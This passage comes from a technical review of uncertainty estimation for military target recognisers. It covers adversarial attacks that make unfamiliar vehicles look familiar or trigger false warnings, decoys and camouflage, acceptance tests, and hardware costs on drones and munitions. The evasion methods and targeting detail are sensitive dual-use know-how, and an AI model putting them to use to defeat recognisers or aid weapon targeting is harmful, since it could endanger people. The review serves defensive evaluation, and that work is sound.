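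The uncertainty score could still have revealed the attack by rising on altered images, so Kopetzki and colleagues measured how well it separated attacked images from clean ones. Guessing would give a result of 50. The evidential network's results ranged from 42.5 to 48.4, depending on the size of the change. The Posterior Network reached 66.9 for small changes but fell to 31.2 for the largest. The lowest possible value with equal numbers of clean and attacked images is 30.7, so at the largest change that network gave nearly all the attacked images lower uncertainty than the clean ones. The Posterior Network and the distilled ensemble were better at detecting a weaker kind of attack.

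### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

Kopetzki and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty score. In one test they altered photographs of house numbers so that networks trained on CIFAR-10 would treat them as familiar, and in another they altered CIFAR-10 photographs so that the networks would treat them as unfamiliar. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve when the largest allowed change to an image was 0.5.

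| Network | No attack | House numbers altered | Familiar photographs altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network of 2018 | 80.3 | 34.6 | 21.7 |
| Posterior Network | 81.8 | 23.3 | 22.4 |
| Prior Network | 54.4 | 19.5 | 17.9 |
| Distilled ensemble | 82.8 | 20.8 | 28.9 |

The lowest value in the experiment, 15.4, is the score for a completely reversed ranking of the two standard test sets. Guessing would score about 28, and most of the attacked networks scored lower. The evidential network did best when the house numbers were the altered images, but was still only slightly better than chance.

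*On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) tested deep ensembles and three single-network methods. The attacker knew the network and altered unfamiliar images to raise its confidence. A system rejected an image if its highest class probability was below 0.9. For networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, the attack cut the ensemble's rejection rate from 44% to 26%, and cut the rate for DUE, which uses a Gaussian process, from 69% to 1%.

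The comparison that makes the ensemble look sturdier than DUE is unfair, because Zeng and colleagues used a weaker, single-step attack on the ensembles and a ten-step attack on the other methods. Their results on house numbers also suggest that the single-step attack was too weak. The ensemble's rejection rate fell from 53% to about 40%, then rose to 59% and 76% as they allowed larger changes. It should not have risen, because an attacker allowed to make large changes can still make small ones.

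Ledda and colleagues used a stronger attack on ensembles and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared an ensemble of five networks, several versions of Monte Carlo dropout and a method based on distances between features, all trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the networks and tried to lower the uncertainty, whether or not the label was right. The ensemble and the version of dropout used during training started with similar uncertainty on familiar photographs. Under the strongest attack, the variance of the predictions fell to around 0.000001 for the ensemble and around 0.0001 for that version of dropout.

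Ledda and colleagues then mixed 600 familiar photographs with 900 from CIFAR-100 and altered the unfamiliar ones. As they allowed larger alterations, the systems began to reject familiar photographs before unfamiliar ones. They conclude that ensembles were the least robust and dropout the most. One possible reason is that the ensemble's five networks are fixed, whereas dropout draws new random masks each time it processes an image, so the attacker cannot prepare for the exact masks. They suggest that adding networks might make an ensemble more robust, but did not test this.

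Dropout's advantage may be too small to help an operator. Its variance of 0.0001 is a hundred times the ensemble's, but both are close to zero, and a practical threshold could easily lie above both. The result also comes from one dataset, and the researchers describe it as preliminary. It is a reason not to assume that an ensemble's better results on natural shift will carry over to attacks by an opponent, but it only weakly supports choosing dropout.

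### False warnings

Ledda and colleagues described attacks that raise uncertainty but left them for later work. Such an attack can work without hiding anything, because if most listed vehicles trigger a warning, operators may stop checking warnings or raise the threshold. Either response lets more unfamiliar vehicles through.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, tested attacks that raise the uncertainty score and attacks that lower it, in a project partly funded by the US Air Force. They trained a small Bayesian network on handwritten digits and used letters as the unfamiliar images. Raising the entropy of the digits was easier than lowering that of the letters. Changing the digits by 0.5, on the same scale as in the tables above, made the score nearly useless. The same change to the letters nearly removed the difference in entropy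 between the two groups.

The asymmetry probably arises because an image can become unlike the training data in many ways but has to change in particular ways to resemble them. For the same reason, dirt, damage and bad weather will raise scores more often than they lower them. The distilled ensemble does not fit the pattern, but the evidential network in the second table above does, since altering familiar photographs did more harm than altering unfamiliar ones.

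An opponent in the field will seldom have a copy of the recogniser. Arce and colleagues tested less informed attackers, but only on a network that predicts the value of wine from 11 measurements. The attacker tried to raise the predicted value from about 1.4 to 3. An attacker who did not know the network's design did almost as well as one who knew everything. With a third of the training data, the attacker missed the target by 0.73 on average, but still moved the prediction more than halfway. That network had only three hidden units, and the result may not hold for image recognisers. But keeping a network's design secret seems a poor defence if an opponent can collect similar data, and MSTAR images are public.

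### What the defenders let the attacker know

A defence that works against an attacker who ignores it may fail against one who plans for it. Ledda and colleagues describe a case from 2017. Feinman and three co-authors used the variance of Monte Carlo dropout to detect attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, and caught 96% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that kept the variance low and got past the detector 98% of the time, although it needed notably large changes to the images.

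Sensoy and colleagues presented their 2018 evidential network as resistant to adversarial perturbations. According to Kopetzki and colleagues, all earlier work used attacks meant to change the predicted label, so the claim did not cover an attacker who targets the evidence. Tests by Kopetzki and colleagues contradict the claim even for strong label attacks.

Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, report the defence closest to military use. With funding from the US Army Research Laboratory, they trained three Bayesian networks on the ten MSTAR vehicle types and used mutual information to flag manipulated radar images. The manipulation, which simulates extra radar reflections from a vehicle, cut the accuracy of ordinary classifiers from 97–98% to 8–48%, depending on its strength. At thresholds that flagged 10% of clean images, the Bayesian networks caught 66–86% of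 manipulated ones. At thresholds that flagged 20%, they caught 81–92%.

The attack was designed to change the label and ignored the uncertainty score. The defenders, however, set each threshold using 50 clean images and 50 images manipulated in the same way as those in the test, and nobody would have such examples of a new attack. If only ten images in 1,000 were manipulated, a threshold that flags 10% of clean images would flag 99 clean images and seven to nine manipulated ones. Every vehicle was of a listed type, so the study does not show how the score would respond to an unlisted one.

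Ye and colleagues also produce a map of the pixels that most influenced the label. Maps of 100 pixels included 69% to 94% of the simulated reflections. Such a map could help an analyst decide whether a flag deserves attention, which an uncertainty score alone cannot do.

Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) adapt an idea from sensor fusion in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*. Their software makes five altered copies of each image, for example by rotating or shifting it slightly, and runs the evidential network on each. It averages the Dirichlet parameters and reduces the averages if the copies produce conflicting evidence. The table gives the share of images the system accepted. The middle row for each dataset uses the average without the reduction for conflict.

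| Trained on | Method | Familiar images accepted | Attacked images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Evidential network of 2018 | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| MNIST | Average over copies | 94.9% | 16.4% |
| MNIST | Average and conflict | 94.2% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Evidential network of 2018 | 67.3% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average over copies | 60.5% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average and conflict | 54.7% | 1.3% |

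Nearly all the improvement comes from averaging over copies, and the measure of conflict adds little. On CIFAR-10, the full method accepted 54.7% of familiar images, down from 67.3%. A stricter threshold on the original network would also have rejected more attacked images, so a fair comparison would set both systems to accept the same share of familiar images.

The attack on CIFAR-10 was mild. With a maximum allowed change of 0.1, the evidential network of Kopetzki and colleagues still scored 85.9 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Barker and colleagues used random noise and standard attacks on the network's loss, but describe no attack that targets the average over copies or the conflict. Their formula also limits the reduction's effect. With their settings, even complete conflict multiplies the uncertainty mass by at most 2.72, so an image with a mass of 0.02 could reach only 0.054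 and might still pass.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training includes attacked inputs in the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. It is the standard way to protect labels, but it may not improve the uncertainty score. Kopetzki and colleagues found that training on label attacks made the labels more robust without making attacks easier to detect.

They also tested whether such training protects the decision to call an image familiar or unfamiliar. They used certificates, which are statistical guarantees that no change below a certain size would alter the decision. After training on label attacks, the evidential network correctly certified 96.6% of house numbers as unfamiliar but only 29.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs as familiar. With more noise in the certification procedure, it correctly certified 8.4% of the house numbers and 84.2% of the photographs.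 None of their training methods protected both groups equally well, and some networks gave wrong decisions that were certified. An operator would have to choose between missing unfamiliar vehicles and wrongly flagging familiar ones.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) proposes evidential adversarial training, in which the simulated attacker tries to distort the evidence instead of the label. The paper compares this method with six other forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Its main metric, which Traub and colleagues recommend, is the average risk of an undetected failure. Accuracy and this risk did not always improve together. One established method had higher accuracy than standard adversarial training (69.9% compared with 68.1%, averaged over clean and attacked photographs) but slightly worse risk (8.00 compared with 7.85). The new method had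 an accuracy of 71.8% and a risk of 6.52.

The improvement is modest. In the simplest training setup, the new method correctly labelled 88.2% of clean photographs and 55.4% of attacked ones. For three strong alternatives, a threshold that limited errors to 5% of accepted answers would have accepted only 18% to 26% of attacked photographs.

The attacker in the main tests knew the network but targeted its labels, so only the simulated attacker in training targeted the evidence. Targeting the evidence may not even be what makes the method work. When the researchers trained with an ordinary label attack instead, accuracy fell by 0.25 percentage points, but the risk improved from 6.67 to 6.38. All the photographs showed listed classes, so the tests did not examine false familiarity. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training of evidential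 networks was sensitive to the weight of the penalty on misleading evidence and could become ineffective.

### From altered pixels to decoys and camouflage

All these attacks change numbers in a data file. Ye and colleagues consider precise pixel changes to a radar image hardly feasible in practice, because an attacker would have to break into the radar system. They regard added reflections as more realistic, since an opponent can alter the vehicle itself. However, they too tested altered MSTAR images rather than altered vehicles. The other studies used photographs, handwriting and tables of measurements.

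Digital tests overstate the attacker's power in one way, because they allow exact control over every pixel. In the field, a sensor records the physical object from a distance and angle that the attacker cannot fully predict, and radar adds speckle. A change that lowers the uncertainty score in a digital test might therefore have no effect in the field.

These tests also make the attacker too weak, because they limit how much the image can change. Researchers set that limit so that a person would not notice the change. But a decoy or a camouflage net can alter an object's whole appearance, and an automatic system may reach its answer before anyone looks at the image. A network that withstands small perturbations may therefore still fail to reject a decoy.

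Decoys correspond most closely to false familiarity. A good decoy of a listed tank has the features that the network learned for that tank, so training encourages the network to give it low uncertainty. Held-out confusers represent decoys better than altered pixels do, because they are real objects that share features with listed targets. They are probably still too easy a test, since nobody built them to deceive a recogniser. Camouflage might change a listed vehicle's label, raise its uncertainty score and cause a warning, or keep the detection software from finding the vehicle, leaving no score to examine.

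### What a fair acceptance test would report

A buyer should ask for results at one threshold, which the developer sets before the test without using the attacks or the unfamiliar vehicles in it. The test report would then include:

- the share of ordinary listed vehicles that the threshold flags
- separate results for wrong labels, false familiarity and false warnings, broken down by vehicle type
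- what the attacker knew, from nothing at all to the network, the uncertainty score and the threshold
- results for attacks of increasing strength, which should never become less successful as the limit on changes is relaxed
- results for physical objects, kept separate from those for altered files, with the sensor, viewing angles and weather

The report should state what the attacker knows. Suppose that, without an attack, a system flags 5% of listed vehicles and 60% of unlisted ones. The rate for unlisted vehicles falls to 55% when an attacker knows the network but ignores the uncertainty score, and to 4% when the attacker targets that score. A developer who ran only the first attack could truthfully call the system robust to adversarial attack.

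## Size, weight and power costs on deployed hardware

An uncertainty score can pass an acceptance test on a workstation but take too long to compute on a drone. A method's hardware requirements depend mainly on how many times a network must run for each image and how many sets of weights the processor must store. Evidential networks have the lowest requirements of the three methods, but those of an ordinary softmax score are just as low.

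### What limits the hardware

Engineers call these limits SWaP, for size, weight and power. On a small drone, the processor and motors share a battery. A hypothetical drone that has a 60 watt-hour battery and draws 120 watts in flight can fly for 30 minutes. Adding a processor that draws 12 watts shortens the flight to about 27 minutes. Adding five such processors would shorten it to 20 minutes, even without accounting for their weight.

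A munition has little internal space and little time for computation. At 200 metres per second, it travels 2.4 metres during a 12-millisecond calculation and 12 metres during a 60-millisecond one. A vehicle can supply plenty of electricity, but its sight often sits in a sealed housing that keeps out dust and water but traps heat. Many processors slow down when they get too hot, which can increase the time per frame.

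The quantities to measure are therefore time per frame, memory, energy per frame and heat. Energy per frame is average power divided by the number of frames processed per second. *Analytical and Convolutional Neural Network-Based Motion-Vector Propagation for Efficient Video Object Detection* (2026) calculates it this way for a Jetson AGX Orin, one of NVIDIA's small computers for robots and vehicles. The power figure is the sum of the power on three of the board's supply lines, including idle power. It is not the total drawn from the wall socket, so a battery might have to supply more.

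A lower power setting can increase the energy used per task. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) measured the size of cucumbers with a Jetson Orin Nano, which used 73% more energy per cucumber at its 7-watt setting than at its 15-watt setting. If the board drew the full 7 and 15 watts, it took about 3.7 times as long per cucumber at the lower setting. An engineer who turns down the power to control heat may therefore use more of the battery for the same work. In the same study, a Raspberry Pi 4 without a fan ran for 30 minutes without slowing down, but used 2.5 times as much energy per cucumber as the Jetson.

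### A frame budget

Monte Carlo dropout needs T passes through one set of weights, a deep ensemble needs one pass through each of M sets, and an evidential network needs one pass through one set. The invented example below assumes that a camera delivers 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 ms per frame, and that each network takes 12 ms per pass and occupies 45 MB. The ResNet-18 that Zamyatin and colleagues used has 11.17 million weights and would be about that size if the software stored them as 32-bit numbers.

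| Invented example | Passes | Sets of weights | Time in sequence | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax or evidential network | 1 | 1 | 12 ms | 45 MB |
| Ensemble of two | 2 | 2 | 24 ms | 90 MB |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 60 ms | 225 MB |
| Dropout, ten passes | 10 | 1 | 120 ms | 45 MB |

The 33 ms between frames is enough for two passes but not five. The ensemble of five could still process every second frame, which would give it 67 ms. It could also run one member on each frame, which takes 12 ms, and combine the last five outputs. But the vehicle may turn or pass behind a tree during those five frames, so the score would mix changes in the image with disagreement between the networks.

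Running the passes in parallel saves time only if a single pass leaves part of the processor idle. It saves less energy than time, because the processor still does the same arithmetic. Dropout sampling can slow detection considerably even on powerful hardware. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) timed an object detector on a workstation graphics processor at 35 ms per image without dropout sampling and 190 ms with it.

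Dropout needs less memory than a deep ensemble. *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis* (2024) compared 100 dropout passes with an ensemble of 20 networks for generating pictures of a simulated combustion process. The ensemble needed 1,440 MB of storage and 235 hours of training, compared with 72 MB and 18 hours for dropout. The ensemble took less time per picture, at 32 ms compared with 77 ms, although each dropout pass took half as long as each ensemble member.

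Repeating only the last layers removes most of the extra time. If the earlier layers take 11.5 of the 12 ms and the last ones take 0.5 ms, five passes through the last layers bring the total to 14 ms. Lekhak and colleagues' landmine classifier has a single dropout layer near the output, so it could use this shortcut for its 100 passes. The drawback is that every pass then uses the same features from the earlier layers.

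Another option is to compute the score only for detected objects. Suppose a detector takes 12 ms to search the frame, and a smaller recogniser takes 2 ms per vehicle. Five recognisers add 10 ms per vehicle, so a frame with two vehicles takes 32 ms, which fits within the frame time, but a third vehicle raises the total to 42 ms, which is too long. The system would fall behind when a convoy appeared, unless it scored each vehicle only once every few frames.

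Engineers could also run the full ensemble only when the first network's confidence is low. This would save time on most images, but if the first network labelled an unlisted tank "T-72" with high confidence, the other four would never process the image. Engineers would also need to measure the savings on the real system. Golovchits and colleagues projected how much time their drone detector could save by ignoring uncertain sensors, but their software processed every sensor's data before selecting which to ignore.

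### Measurements on embedded processors

A single detector pass can leave no time for a second before the next frame. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes a detector for small objects in drone images, with no uncertainty method beyond its ordinary detection scores. On a Jetson Orin Nano, it took 41.2 ms per image and drew up to 11.4 watts, which is at most 0.47 joules per image. It therefore ran at 24.3 frames a second, just above the 20 that the paper gives as the usual minimum for slow-flying drones. Five such detectors run in sequence would manage about five frames a second and use up to 2.3 joules per frame. On the larger Jetson AGX Orin, one pass took about 15 ms, so two passes, but not five, would fit into the 33 ms available per frame at 30 frames a second.

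*GraphPerf-RT* (2025) reports prediction times for an evidential network on embedded processors. The network predicts how long a program will run and how much energy it will use at different processor settings, so it does not recognise images. One prediction from the 12.4 MB model took 2.1 ms on a Jetson TX2, 4.3 ms on a Jetson Orin NX and 6.4 ms on the CPU of a RUBIK Pi.

The paper also lists 10.5 ms for an ensemble of five and 42 ms for 20 dropout passes. These are exactly five and 20 times the evidential network's 2.1 ms, so the researchers probably calculated these times instead of measuring them. If so, the times may be too high, because the 2.1 ms includes preparing the input, which an ensemble would need to do only once.

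*Hardware-Aware Neural Dropout Search for Reliable Uncertainty Prediction on FPGA* (2024) tested dropout on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular network. A ResNet took 15.4 ms with ordinary dropout and more than 18 ms with each of two other kinds. In a separate comparison on handwritten digits, the FPGA was 33 times as energy-efficient as a graphics processor. The ResNet design used 82% of the chip's block memory but only 5% of its dedicated multipliers. A chip with so little spare memory suits dropout better than a deep ensemble, because dropout stores only one set of weights.

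Limited memory can rule out an ensemble. *TCUQ* (2025) tested uncertainty methods on microcontrollers, which have far less memory than a Jetson. For CIFAR-10 photographs, even a deep ensemble of very small networks (ResNet-8) did not fit on the smaller chip.

These measurements were made on different networks and processors, so they cannot be used to calculate ratios between the three methods. A fair comparison would time all three with the same target recogniser on the same board, running each until the board's temperature stabilised.

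### Low-precision arithmetic

Engineers often compress a network by quantization, which stores its weights, and sometimes its intermediate values, with fewer bits. Going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the weights of a ResNet-18 from 45 to 11 MB, so an ensemble of five compressed networks would need 56 MB, not much more than one uncompressed network. Compression could therefore let an ensemble fit in limited memory, provided that the uncertainty score remains reliable.

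Compressing a network to 8 bits often preserves the quality of its uncertainty estimates. *On the Effects of Quantisation on Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) tested Monte Carlo dropout and two other Bayesian methods with integers of 8 bits or fewer, and found no substantial loss of accuracy or uncertainty quality. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) compressed models that match images with text, and found that some 8-bit versions detected unfamiliar images better than the originals did. But this result covers only versions that had kept nearly all their accuracy. When models were compressed without retraining, accuracy fell by more than 5% in relative terms in 44% of the tests.

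Compressing a network to 4 bits is much riskier than compressing it to 8 or 6. Kuang and Wong (2026), in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, compressed both the weights and the intermediate values of small image networks. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most 0.2 percentage points at 8 bits and 1.3 points at 6 bits, but by 12 to 17 points at 4 bits. The highest softmax probability also became worse at flagging unfamiliar photographs at 4 bits, where the area under the precision–recall curve fell by 9.5 to 19.2 points. It fell most in the networks pre-trained on the larger photograph collection.

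Compressing only a network's weights can do damage that tests on clean images mostly miss. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) reduced one network's weights to 4 bits, which cut its size from 84 to 26 MB. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points on clean photographs, but by 5.7 points, from 39.5% to 33.8%, on photographs with severely altered contrast. A small added layer recovered nearly half of those 5.7 points. A ResNet-50 lost almost no accuracy, but its file shrank only from 98 to 91 MB, so the test is weak evidence about compressed convolutional networks, which many radar recognisers use.

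Compression can also make a network rely more on the background. Bouguerra and colleagues found that simple compression widened the relative gap in accuracy between photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings by 2.6 points at 8 bits and 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. This is a concern for recognisers trained on MSTAR, where Shaya found that a strip of background alone could identify most vehicles.

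Lower numerical precision does not always make a model run faster. Bouguerra and colleagues only simulated low precision in their main tests. When they ran one model with real 8-bit code on a desktop graphics processor, memory fell from 580 to 178 MB, but the time per batch rose from 12.3 to 90.9 ms because the software had to convert the weights back during each calculation. In the cucumber study, 16-bit arithmetic made detection on the Jetson 2.57 times as fast. Converting the whole detector to 8 bits broke it, but it worked again when the final detection layers were left unconverted.

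Evidential networks may need the same exception for their final layer. Suppose a ten-class network produces between 0 and 10,000 units of evidence, and the software rounds each output to one of 256 evenly spaced levels, about 39 units apart. Rounding then changes 19 units of evidence for a single class to zero, which raises the uncertainty mass from 0.34 to 1, but changes 20 units to 39, which lowers it from 0.33 to 0.20. Two nearly identical images could fall on opposite sides of any threshold between 0.20 and 1.

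Whatever the method, engineers should set the uncertainty threshold on the compressed network. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) did this for three language models, and error rates stayed below the 10% target at every precision. One model's scores showed more uncertainty at 4 bits, so it withheld more answers. With a threshold from the uncompressed model, the error rate might have changed unnoticed.

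### Cheaper ensembles

Several designs keep part of an ensemble's benefit while using fewer resources. The table compares them with a single network. The first three rows assume four members based on ResNet-18, and the last uses an example from Zhou and colleagues.

| Design | Stored weights | Arithmetic per image |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate networks | 4 times | 4 times |
| Shared weights (BatchEnsemble) | 1.004 times | about 4 times |
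| Separate last layers | about 1.001 times | about the same |
| Large network with a small one | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |

BatchEnsemble gives each member two short lists of multipliers for every layer. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024 numbers. The processor must still calculate every member's answer. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) lists the same number of operations for BatchEnsemble as for a deep ensemble of four. Training is not much faster either, at 61 minutes compared with 75 for the deep ensemble of Zamyatin and colleagues.

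BatchEnsemble loses nearly all the disagreement between members. A version with more multipliers raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.888 to 0.911, but its accuracy on clean photographs was a point below the single network's. Zamyatin and colleagues note that earlier, more favourable results came from larger networks trained for longer, so the design may do better at that scale.

In a last-layer ensemble, the members share all but the final part of the network. The version in *probly* (2026) trains ten separate final layers on shared features. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) duplicates a larger part, using several decoders to label pixels from the output of one shared encoder. Zhou and colleagues report that last-layer ensembles bring weaker and less consistent benefits than deep ensembles, and that single networks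 sometimes do better.

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues proposed pairing a large network with a much smaller "sidekick". In one example, the large network has 89 million parameters and needs 15 billion operations per image, while the small one has 9 million parameters and needs 1.6 billion. The software multiplies each network's logits by a weight chosen using familiar images, adds them and applies softmax. The uncertainty score is one minus the highest probability.

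Such a pair would take about 13 ms of the hypothetical frame budget if running time were proportional to the amount of arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues found that running time and arithmetic were closely related on a data-centre graphics processor, but this may not hold on a drone's processor. In almost every test, the pairs separated right answers from wrong ones better than the large network alone, usually with 10% to 20% more computation.

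The tests included covariate shift but no new classes. The score also does not directly measure disagreement between the two networks, and the large network's logits can get up to seven times the weight of the small one's. If the large network labelled a tank outside its class list "T-72" with high confidence, the small network's uncertainty might barely change the score. An engineer could compute mutual information from the same two networks with almost no extra computation, but would have to test whether it works when one network is much less accurate than the other.

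### What the single pass is worth

Researchers often choose evidential networks for speed. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) argues that they suit real-time drone detection because dropout and ensembles take longer with every added pass. Speed is a good reason to prefer them to an ensemble that cannot process each frame in time, but not to softmax entropy, which also needs one pass and works with a recogniser already in service.

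A feature-distance score needs only slightly more memory and computation. The nearest-neighbour detector of Rainey and colleagues uses 256 features per image. Storing these for the 3,671 training images of the standard MSTAR test would take 3.8 MB as 32-bit numbers. Comparing a new image with all of them takes about 940,000 multiplications, while one pass through a ResNet-18 takes hundreds of millions. The method needs no retraining, but its memory and search time grow with the number of training images.

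An evidential network, by contrast, needs either a new loss function and at least some retraining or a trained ensemble to distil, and it can lose accuracy. In *A Critical Synthesis*, accuracy fell drastically when one output layer produced both the labels and the evidence, so the researchers gave the evidence a separate layer. The extra layer adds little time, but the evidence no longer determines the label, so the two can contradict each other.

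The choice between single-pass scores depends on how well they detect unfamiliar vehicles. Evidential networks did not consistently outperform simpler scores in Golovchits and colleagues' drone tests, and feature distances proved unreliable in Lee and Kim's radar tests. When there is time for only one pass, an engineer can first compute softmax entropy and a feature distance from the existing recogniser, then switch to a retrained evidential version only if it detects held-out vehicles better.
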